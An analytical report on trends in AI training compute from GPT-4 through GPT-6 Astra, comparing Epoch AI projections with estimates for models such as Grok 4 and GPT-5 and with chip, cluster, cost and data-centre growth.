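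xAI was also not unusual in the total amount of compute it had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks the company, now called SpaceXAI, as probably only fifth among the leading developers in 2025. Its rivals spent their compute differently. Transformer reported that they had put much of it into reasoning and into experiments with more efficient training methods, which for a time offered similar gains at a much lower cost. So the absence of a known run of this size elsewhere is better evidence about what other companies wanted to do than about what they could do.

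Still, the 2025 record depends more on one company, xAI, than the 2023 record did on OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra overtook GPT-4 in training compute within nine months, whereas Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch 14 months after its release.

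## GPT-5 and the best-performing models that used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four weeks after Grok 4, and probably trained it with about a tenth as much compute. Epoch AI put its central estimate at about 5e25 FLOP and thought the true figure was probably under 1e26. The projection band for that date runs from 4.0e26 to 1.3e27 FLOP, or 8 to 26 times the central estimate. By that estimate, GPT-5 also used no more compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had announced twenty months earlier.

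This doesn't count against the projection for the largest runs, because Grok 4 was already inside the band. But the trend can give a badly wrong estimate for a particular model. On the prediction market *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, a commenter took Epoch's 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3, applied a doubling time of about five months, and got around 1e27 FLOP for GPT-5. OpenAI's usual 100x step up from GPT-4 would have given 2.1e27. These figures are 20 and 42 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

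### How Epoch arrived at 5e25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's pre-training compute and then assumed that reinforcement learning added between 10% and 200%, making the total 1.1 to 3 times the pre-training compute. A total of 5e25 FLOP implies that pre-training took between 1.7e25 and 4.5e25 FLOP, about the range Epoch gave for GPT-4o.

If reinforcement learning tripled GPT-5's total training compute, pre-training would need to exceed only 3.3e25 FLOP for the total to pass 1e26, and 3.3e25 is less than Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4o. If reinforcement learning added only 10%, pre-training would need to exceed 9.1e25. The estimate of "probably under 1e26" therefore depends on OpenAI not having combined a fairly large base model with a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

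Training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a model with few active parameters, which takes little compute to run, can still take a lot to train. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, a small open model that it released the same week as GPT-5. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3.0e24 FLOP. The model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so if nearly all of the time went to pre-training, the usual formula implies about 98 trillion tokens, six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If OpenAI used that much data for GPT-5, pre-training alone would have passed 1e26 FLOP if the model has more than about 170 billion active parameters, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number.

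Even so, the estimate of GPT-5's compute would have to be eight times too low for the model to reach the bottom of the band. The comparison with GPT-4.5 is less certain. Epoch AI's view that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5 makes sense if GPT-4.5 took about 2.6e26 FLOP, the middle estimate based on hardware. If it took 6.4e25 FLOP, the estimate based on test scores, the two models would be too close to rank.

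### Why OpenAI would train a smaller model

According to Epoch AI, developers until recently typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, with the first reasoning models, they found ways to make post-training much more productive, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

When pre-training uses 100 times as much compute as post-training, tripling post-training raises the total from 101 units to 103, while tripling pre-training raises it to 301. A developer with a limited number of chips would therefore try post-training first.

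Epoch also thought the new techniques made it possible to cut pre-training by roughly ten times without losing performance. It illustrated this with round numbers:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Same performance, with reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. The $22 million in the second row is not an estimate of GPT-5's cost. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, it buys about 1.6e25 FLOP, a third of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. At the same rate, GPT-5 would cost about $70 million. The difference is reasonable because OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to outperform GPT-4.5, not just match it.

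This explains why a smaller model could be good enough, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, which should have produced something better still. Epoch says the techniques weren't ready at that scale. In reinforcement learning, a larger model takes more time and compute for each attempt at a problem. Developers also need many trial runs to find out what works, and they need good training problems, which take time to design and collect.

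OpenAI could have waited, but Epoch thinks competition made this unattractive, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since at least November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a much smaller model, and had seen this as "a big disaster".

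You also pointed to a shortage of chips. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. The shortage is a good reason not to expect a 1e27 FLOP run in 2025, but it can't explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, since 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 5e25 FLOP in about 15 days. The immaturity of the new methods and the lack of time are better explanations for GPT-5's smaller size.

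OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to serve. Epoch mentions this but isn't sure how much it mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, using its outputs to train a smaller, cheaper one. This outside reconstruction of OpenAI's reasons fits the known facts well, but nobody has confirmed it with internal evidence.

### Compute among the best-performing models

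GPT-5 was an extreme case of a pattern that dates from 2023. The table lists models that led or nearly led major tests when they were released. Choosing them took some judgement, since no model was best at everything. The compute estimates, except GPT-5's, come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP.

| Model | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
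| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 | leaked hardware details |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6e25 | 0.8 | inferred from test scores |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | inferred from test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | 1.7 | inferred from test scores |
| o1 | December 2024 | none | unknown | probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4e25 | 1.6 | range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, from a remark about cost |
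| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | none | unknown | Epoch believes it exceeded 1e25 |
| o3 | April 2025 | none | under 3 | Epoch's later statement, without a figure |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | 7 | speculative, probably 5e25 to 2e26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5e25 | 2.4 | size of pre-training and of reinforcement learning |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, a period of 2.4 years, the growth rate is

(5e25 ÷ 2.1e25)^(1/2.4) = 1.4x a year

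If GPT-5 used 1e26 FLOP, the growth rate is 1.9x a year. Growth of 4x a year would have required 5.9e26 FLOP, almost 12 times Epoch's estimate, a gap too large for ordinary errors to explain.

In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Over two and a half years, a threefold increase is growth of less than 1.6x a year. Epoch put growth among the most compute-intensive models at 5x a year, which would be a factor of 56 over the same period. It explained the difference by saying that the models trained with the most compute didn't necessarily perform best.

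Epoch cited Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a model that used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming its rivals, but Epoch's own preliminary estimate for Behemoth is only 2.5 times its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch may have raised the Behemoth estimate since. Grok 4 is a better example. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

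Claude Opus 4 is the entry most likely to change the conclusion. Growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4 was 2.5x a year at Epoch's central estimate, and between 1.5x and 2.8x across its range. That is much faster than 1.4x but well short of 4x. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no compute figure, but it could matter just as much. If Google used 3e26 FLOP to train it, a model near the top of the rankings would have been on the 4x trend from GPT-4.

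Compute estimates inferred from test scores tend to be too high for newer models, which would normally make growth appear too fast, so they are less of a problem here than elsewhere. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is instead based on Anthropic's remark that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars, a figure that is hard to reconcile with a training run on the scale of Grok 3.

Better methods can account for much of the improvement that extra compute didn't provide. At Sevilla's rate, they cut the compute needed for the same performance threefold each year, or 14-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Actual compute also grew 2.4-fold, so by this estimate GPT-5 is comparable to a model trained with GPT-4's methods and 33 times GPT-4's compute. This is only a rough guide, because Sevilla gave the figure before reasoning models existed, but it shows how a model could improve a lot with a relatively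 small increase in training compute.

### What to count as training compute

The first of two arguments that figures like 5e25 FLOP understate the compute OpenAI used to develop GPT-5 is that they leave out experiments. Epoch AI thinks the total was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Both numbers rely on projections by The Information, a technology news outlet, and the $5 billion figure also includes a guess about how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over time.

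In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total computing power had quadrupled during 2025. About half went to research and development that year, a smaller share than in 2024. If the 2024 share was two-thirds, research and development compute roughly tripled while the flagship model's final training run got smaller.

GPT-5 isn't a sign that OpenAI needed less compute. But adding the compute for experiments doesn't bring GPT-5 back to the projection, because Epoch's 4-5x yearly rate describes only final training runs. A comparison that includes experiments for GPT-5 has to include them for GPT-3 and GPT-4 too, and much less information is available about the experiments for those models.

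The other argument is about synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. Epoch asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated some of its data. This additional compute can be counted narrowly or broadly.

The narrow method counts only the compute used to generate the text. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 600 billion active parameters (one outside guess for GPT-4.5) would need 1.2e25 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. That would add about a quarter to GPT-5's total.

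The broad way also counts the larger model's own training. If GPT-4.5 wrote data for GPT-5 (which is possible, but Epoch raises it only as a hypothetical), the totals would be:

| Estimate used for GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together (FLOP) | Compared with the August 2025 band |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4e25 (test scores) | 1.1e26 | 3.5 times below |
| 2.6e26 (middle of the hardware range) | 3.1e26 | 1.3 times below |
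| 5.6e26 (top of the hardware range) | 6.1e26 | inside |

With the middle estimate, GPT-5 almost reaches the band. But the same training run could then count towards every later model that learned from it, and a growth rate calculated from such totals would partly measure how often developers reuse old models. It seems better to keep the narrow definition, even though it misses something.

The synthetic data argument also doesn't apply to every model in the series. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its low compute figure doesn't leave out a contribution from a bigger model.

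### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the shift to smaller models to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, post-training would match pre-training after eight months. Tripling post-training would then double the compute for the whole run, whereas tripling it at the 1% level would add only 2%. Epoch thought post-training couldn't keep growing this fast for much more than a year, after which developers would have to increase total training compute again.

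In September 2025 Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips, including those at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch was mainly unsure whether developers could find enough good data for pre-training and enough suitable problems for reinforcement learning.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, took a similar view. Transformer quotes him as saying that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Josh You didn't expect a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

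OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said it had built the model on its largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. If "largest" refers to compute, the forecast was correct. It could also refer to the number of chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. When asked whether Astra involved a new pre-training run, he declined to discuss internal details.

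The type of chip makes the higher compute figure more likely. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as naming the Grace Blackwell NVLink72 system. (The article's text says 100,000 server racks, but each rack holds 72 GPUs, so the headline's figure of 100,000 GPUs must be right.) Each of its GPUs peaks at about 2.5e15 16-bit operations per second, 2.5 times the H100's peak. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 8.6e24 FLOP a day.

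The duration of the run is unknown, but it is easy to calculate how long OpenAI would have needed to reach various totals:

| Total to reach | FLOP | Days with 16-bit arithmetic | Days with 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, from test scores | 6.4e25 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4.5, middle of the hardware range | 2.6e26 | 30 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 58 | 29 |
| GPT-4.5, top of the hardware range | 5.6e26 | 65 | 32 |
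| 4x a year from GPT-3, September 2026 | 1.8e27 | 208 | 104 |
| 5x a year from GPT-3, September 2026 | 7.2e27 | 833 | 417 |

A training run of two or three months would have exceeded nearly every compute estimate for GPT-4.5. That length is a modest assumption, since GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 probably each took at least as long, so the forecast probably held.

It could still have failed if OpenAI used the full cluster only for reinforcement learning on top of an older, smaller base model. Utilisation is much lower at that stage (Epoch assumes 5 to 20%), so the cluster would need 60 to 240 days to add 2.6e26 FLOP. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which suggests that OpenAI did more than add a new final stage to an old model. The announcement gives no compute figure.

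Epoch had not published an estimate for Astra by early December 2026 either, as far as its main pages show. Its summary of findings still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run almost three weeks after Astra's release, and the ten newest items on its *Our latest work* page, which go up to 3 December, don't include an estimate for Astra. This is probably because Epoch had too little information, not because it thought Astra was smaller than Grok 4.

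Exceeding GPT-4.5's training compute was also a low bar for a model released 18 months later, because it only required OpenAI to return to a scale it had already reached. Doing so is weak evidence that compute had gone back to growing 4x to 5x a year. To reach even the level implied by 4x yearly growth since GPT-3, Astra would have needed nearly seven months of training on 100,000 chips, or half that time with 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

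A 90-day run at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision would have used about 7.8e26 FLOP. That would be almost 16 times the estimate for GPT-5, which came 13 months earlier. Growth since GPT-4 would still average only 2.8x a year, because the large increase in 2026 would follow more than two years in which the best-performing models used little more compute than GPT-4.

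## Whether chips, spending and training time grew fast enough, and what is known of 2026

The inputs of the hardware estimate provide another check on the growth rate. If compute grew 4-5x a year, the product of the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the length of the training run must have grown that fast. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three of these inputs, using frontier models since 2018.

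| Input | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

Growth rates multiply, so each input's share is the logarithm of its rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms. For the number of chips, this is

ln(1.69) ÷ [ln(1.69) + ln(1.53) + ln(1.41)] = 0.525 ÷ 1.294 = 0.41

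Epoch's own figure is 0.40, the median over repeated samples of the models. The other two shares in the table come from the same formula.

Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly. Epoch attributes the difference to gaps in the data, because the three fits don't all cover the same models. When it multiplied the inputs for each model with data on all three, the product grew 4.3x a year (3.6x to 4.9x). Utilisation also seems to have grown about 1.1x a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and left it out of the calculation.

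The 4.3x and 4.2x figures were bound to be close, because for models with a hardware estimate, Epoch calculated the training compute from the same chips, speeds and durations. The decomposition is therefore more useful for showing where the growth came from than for confirming its rate. The increase in the number of chips contributed the most, and its share was higher still among the top five models, at 48%. This fits an Epoch AI finding that most of the growth in compute for all models since 2010 came from higher spending.

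### Clusters and costs as a check

Data on clusters are a better test, because they don't depend on knowing the details of a particular model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6x a year. Together these amount to growth of 2.5x a year, which Epoch AI dates from 2019. Epoch calculates that xAI's Colossus could repeat GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours.

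If the largest runs always used the same share of a leading cluster, training compute would grow at the clusters' rate multiplied by the growth in run length. Epoch AI estimated from 38 models that training runs for the top five language models have become 1.4x longer each year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x). Multiplying the clusters' yearly growth of 2.5x by 1.4 gives 3.5x a year, or about 12x every two years. Rising utilisation would bring the yearly figure to 3.9x.

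Multiplying the yearly growth in training costs by the yearly improvement in performance per dollar should also give the growth in compute. The cost of a run depends on its chip-hours, so it already reflects both the number of chips and the length of the run.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2023 (95% interval 2.0x to 3.1x). Without Google's TPUs, whose cost they had to estimate because Google doesn't sell the chips, the rate was 2.9x. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives 3.5x. Cottier and colleagues also found that the up-front price of the hardware grew 2.5x a year. That price doesn't depend on how long a run lasts, so run length has to be accounted for separately.

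Performance per dollar improved by 1.35x a year in Epoch's long-run estimate and by 1.49x a year since 2023 on the dashboard. These are the results of the different combinations:

| Inputs | Calculation | Implied growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, run length and chip speed | 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 | 3.6x |
| Cluster performance and run length | 2.5 × 1.4 | 3.5x |
| The same, with utilisation | 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.1 | 3.9x |
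| Training cost to 2023 | 2.4 × 1.35 | 3.2x |
| Training cost to 2023, without TPUs | 2.9 × 1.35 | 3.9x |
| Up-front hardware price and run length | 2.5 × 1.35 × 1.4 | 4.7x |
| Training cost on the dashboard | 3.5 × 1.35 to 1.49 | 4.7x to 5.2x |

The inputs roughly support growth of 4x a year. Only the dashboard's cost trend reaches 5x, and only at the top of its range. The cost trends have the same weakness as the decomposition, because researchers calculate costs from the same estimates of chips and training time. The cluster data are more independent and suggest growth of slightly less than 4x a year.

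Grok 4 provides a rough test of the two cost trends. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's cost at $40 million, counting electricity and only the part of the hardware's value that the run used up. From there, growth of 2.4x a year gives about $310 million by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, and growth of 3.5x gives about $740 million. Epoch's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 uses a rental price per chip-hour, and in the 2024 paper rental prices roughly doubled the estimated cost of a run on average. The comparable figure is therefore around $250 million, which favours the slower trend. However, this is only one run, and its chip-hours are also an estimate.

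The cluster calculation could also be too low. Developers can train across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, so a run can grow faster than any one cluster. Growth at single sites has also sped up. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre grew 3.3x a year from August 2024 to mid-2026. With runs getting 1.4x longer each year, that would support growth of 4.6x a year in training compute.

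The 3.3x figure is rough and was fitted to ten record-holding observations. When Epoch varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, the fitted rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x. The figure still suggests that the hardware for 4-5x growth was arriving in 2025 and 2026.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Longer training runs provided about a third of the growth since 2018, and this source of growth will run out sooner than the others. A developer who starts a run early gets more training time but has to use older chips and methods, so someone who starts later with better ones can catch up.

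Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x a year for the same money. Together, a dollar of training buys about 4.05 times as much each year. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and starts training L years before it. Ignoring growth in budgets, the value of the run is then proportional to

L × 4.05^(-L)

which is highest when L is 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or 0.715 years. That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's median estimate for the longest sensible run. Epoch's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of improvement in training methods is so uncertain.

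The curve is quite flat near its peak. A six-month run and a twelve-month run each achieve about 94% of the maximum, while a three-month run achieves 67%. Extending a run from six months to nine therefore adds little, and developers might reasonably stop well before the limit.

If current trends continue, training runs will reach the length limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Extending Epoch's trend backwards from that date implies runs of about four months in February 2025. xAI seems to have trained Grok 3 for about that long (83 to 134 days, depending on the estimate), so the largest runs had probably not reached the limit yet.

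Once training runs stop getting longer, yearly compute growth falls by a factor of 1.4, from 4x to 2.9x or from 5x to 3.6x. If this happened in May 2027, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 3.4 times less compute than if runs had kept getting longer.

Epoch presents the slowdown only as a possibility because developers could make up the difference with more chips, by building clusters faster or connecting more clusters together. The number of chips per run would then have to grow about 2.4x a year instead of 1.7x.

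### The visible record at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was still Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. The projection band for December 2026 runs from 2.5e27 to 1.0e28 FLOP, or 5 to 20 times as much. This is the widest gap so far. The band was 5 to 10 times the largest publicly estimated run just before GPT-4, and 3 to 9 times in December 2024.

Measured from GPT-3, growth in record training compute has fallen to 3.1x a year, the same rate as in December 2024. Grok 3 set a new record two months later, ending a 14-month pause that began after Gemini Ultra. The current pause has already lasted 17 months.

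However, the available record of training compute is less informative than it was two years ago. In December 2024, Epoch had estimates for most leading models, several of them inferred from test scores. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a note that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. The models at the top of Epoch's capability index in November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, come from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which discloses training compute.

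Epoch's statement that Grok 4 is the largest known training run may also be out of date, because other information in the same September 2026 summary was at least three months old. The summary listed the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest known data centre, with a peak computing speed equal to that of about 700,000 H100 chips. But according to Epoch's own data, Meta's Prometheus site had overtaken it in late May.

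The record may be flat because developers went 17 months without training anything much larger than Grok 4, or because they trained larger models whose size outsiders can't estimate. The available hardware makes the second explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

### What the largest sites could have supplied

The largest known data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A 100-day run on the whole site at 40% utilisation would supply

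1,500,000 × 9.9e14 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 = 5.1e27 FLOP

which is about ten times Grok 4 and well inside the December band. A run of 49 days would be enough to reach the bottom of the band. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, 100 days would supply about 1.0e28 FLOP, which is at the top.

Several things make this a generous upper figure for a model already released by December:

- Colossus 2 was smaller for most of the year. Epoch AI put it at 560,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 and expected 1.1 million in July. With 1.1 million, 100 days would supply 3.8e27 FLOP.
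- SpaceXAI shares the site. Epoch lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users too, and if SpaceXAI kept only half of the full capacity, its 100-day total would be 2.6e27, barely inside the band.
- A data centre isn't necessarily one training cluster. Epoch warns that a company might not use a site this way even if all its servers are connected.
- Serving users and running experiments take up capacity as well.

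According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A company in the middle of a record-breaking training run would probably be less willing to rent out so much capacity. The deal makes it more plausible that Anthropic had the hardware for such a run, though it may have wanted the chips mainly to serve its customers.

The site data help bound the size of OpenAI's training run for GPT-6 Astra. That run used at least 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s. Epoch's figure for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was also 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 until at least late March 2026, and it had doubled by late May.

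If OpenAI had used all of that capacity for the 150 days from late December to late May, at 40% utilisation, the total would be 1.3e27 FLOP. That is more than twice Grok 4's training compute, but below the 1.8e27 FLOP that 4x yearly growth implies for September 2026. Astra could have reached the band with 8-bit arithmetic, a longer run or additional chips. Under the most natural assumptions, its training compute was somewhat below the band and probably above the visible record.

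Growth in the capacity of the largest data centre may now pause. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no data centre to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a site in Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion to bring capacity back to the trend around the end of 2027.

Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would bring training compute to about 9.4e27 FLOP by mid-November 2027. A run using all of Colossus 2 would need about six months to reach that. Developers could shorten the run by training across several sites, which Epoch describes as uncommon today and demonstrated only below the largest scale.

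### How much of their compute developers could use

The largest developers increased their total compute about as fast as the projection requires. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or 4.1x a year. OpenAI published the electrical capacity behind these estimates, so they rest on better evidence than most figures for individual training runs.

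In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

If each dollar also bought 1.35 to 1.49 times as much computing every year, OpenAI's spending would support 4.1x to 4.5x growth in its total compute. But Epoch AI noted in May that prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026, so each dollar probably bought less compute than the long-run trend suggests.

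A developer's total compute doesn't closely indicate the size of its largest training run, because final runs use a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI's spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed theirs when they went public. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

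The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for a video model. Excluding the company's video models lowers its share to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on those models. A tenth or slightly more therefore seems typical, but the data cover only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars.

OpenAI's figures give an idea of what a tenth would mean in 2026:

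1. OpenAI began the year with 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If that quadrupled again by December, the average over the year was about 3.8 million.
2. Half of the compute went to research and development in 2025. The same share in 2026 would be 1.9 million.
3. A tenth of that is 190,000 H100-equivalents, running all year.
4. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.4e27 FLOP.

This total for all of OpenAI's final runs that year is just below the bottom of the December band. If the largest run took half of it, that run would have used 1.2e27 FLOP. OpenAI could have reached the band only by giving final runs a larger share than in 2024.

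It could easily have done that, since all of its research and development compute would come to about 2.4e28 FLOP, ten times as much. For a few years, the largest run could therefore grow faster or slower than a developer's total compute, depending on how much of that total the company chooses to use on one model. OpenAI, for example, used only a small share of its compute to train GPT-5.

### Chip production sets a slower pace

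The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than projected. The combined computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

The largest training run could grow 4x while chip sales grow 2.5x, because the leading developers can take a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have been doing so, and Epoch AI estimated that they used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

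Suppose their share was 20% and their compute keeps growing 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than chip production.

Keeping up 4x growth beyond that point would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips, starting from what Epoch puts at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. The limit comes well after 2026, so it can't explain the flat record, but it makes the projection harder to extend to 2030 than it looked in 2024, when Epoch asked mainly what was technically possible.

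Money might become a problem earlier, but the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's construction plans to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But a June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow the difference as long as lenders expect the investment to pay off.

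### The forecast of 30 models above 1e26 FLOP

In May 2025, Epoch AI also forecast how many notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP, which tests how many developers keep up with the leader. It projected about 10 such models by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027, assuming that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6x a year. A conservative scenario gave about 10 models by 2027, and an aggressive one gave about 80.

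Public estimates put the count far below this, at two to four models by August 2025. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are above the threshold by any of the estimates. Claude Opus 4 is probably above it, and GPT-4.5 is above it only if the hardware estimate is right.

The count could be even lower under Epoch's rules, which include only models with a new training run. DeepSeek's R1, for example, doesn't count separately from V3, the model it was built on. If xAI built Grok 4 by adding reinforcement learning to Grok 3's pre-training, the two would count as one. Epoch's main pages showed no updated count as of early December 2026.

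A low count wouldn't necessarily mean that developers trained fewer large models than Epoch expected. Epoch based the projection on the number of models with known or estimated training compute, and it judged that including the others would make little difference. That judgment was reasonable in early 2025 but looks worse now that so many leading models have no estimate.

Investment has probably overtaken the conservative scenario, in which spending levels off once developers finish the clusters already under construction, and the largest cluster costs $30 billion by 2030. Epoch's September 2026 summary put New Carlisle's capital cost at $35 billion, but that figure is for a whole data centre, while the scenario counts only the hardware for a single training run.

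There was also no shortage of chips for runs of this size. At 40% utilisation, a run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so 30 such runs would take about 88 million. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to complete all 30 runs in about two weeks if they used every chip.
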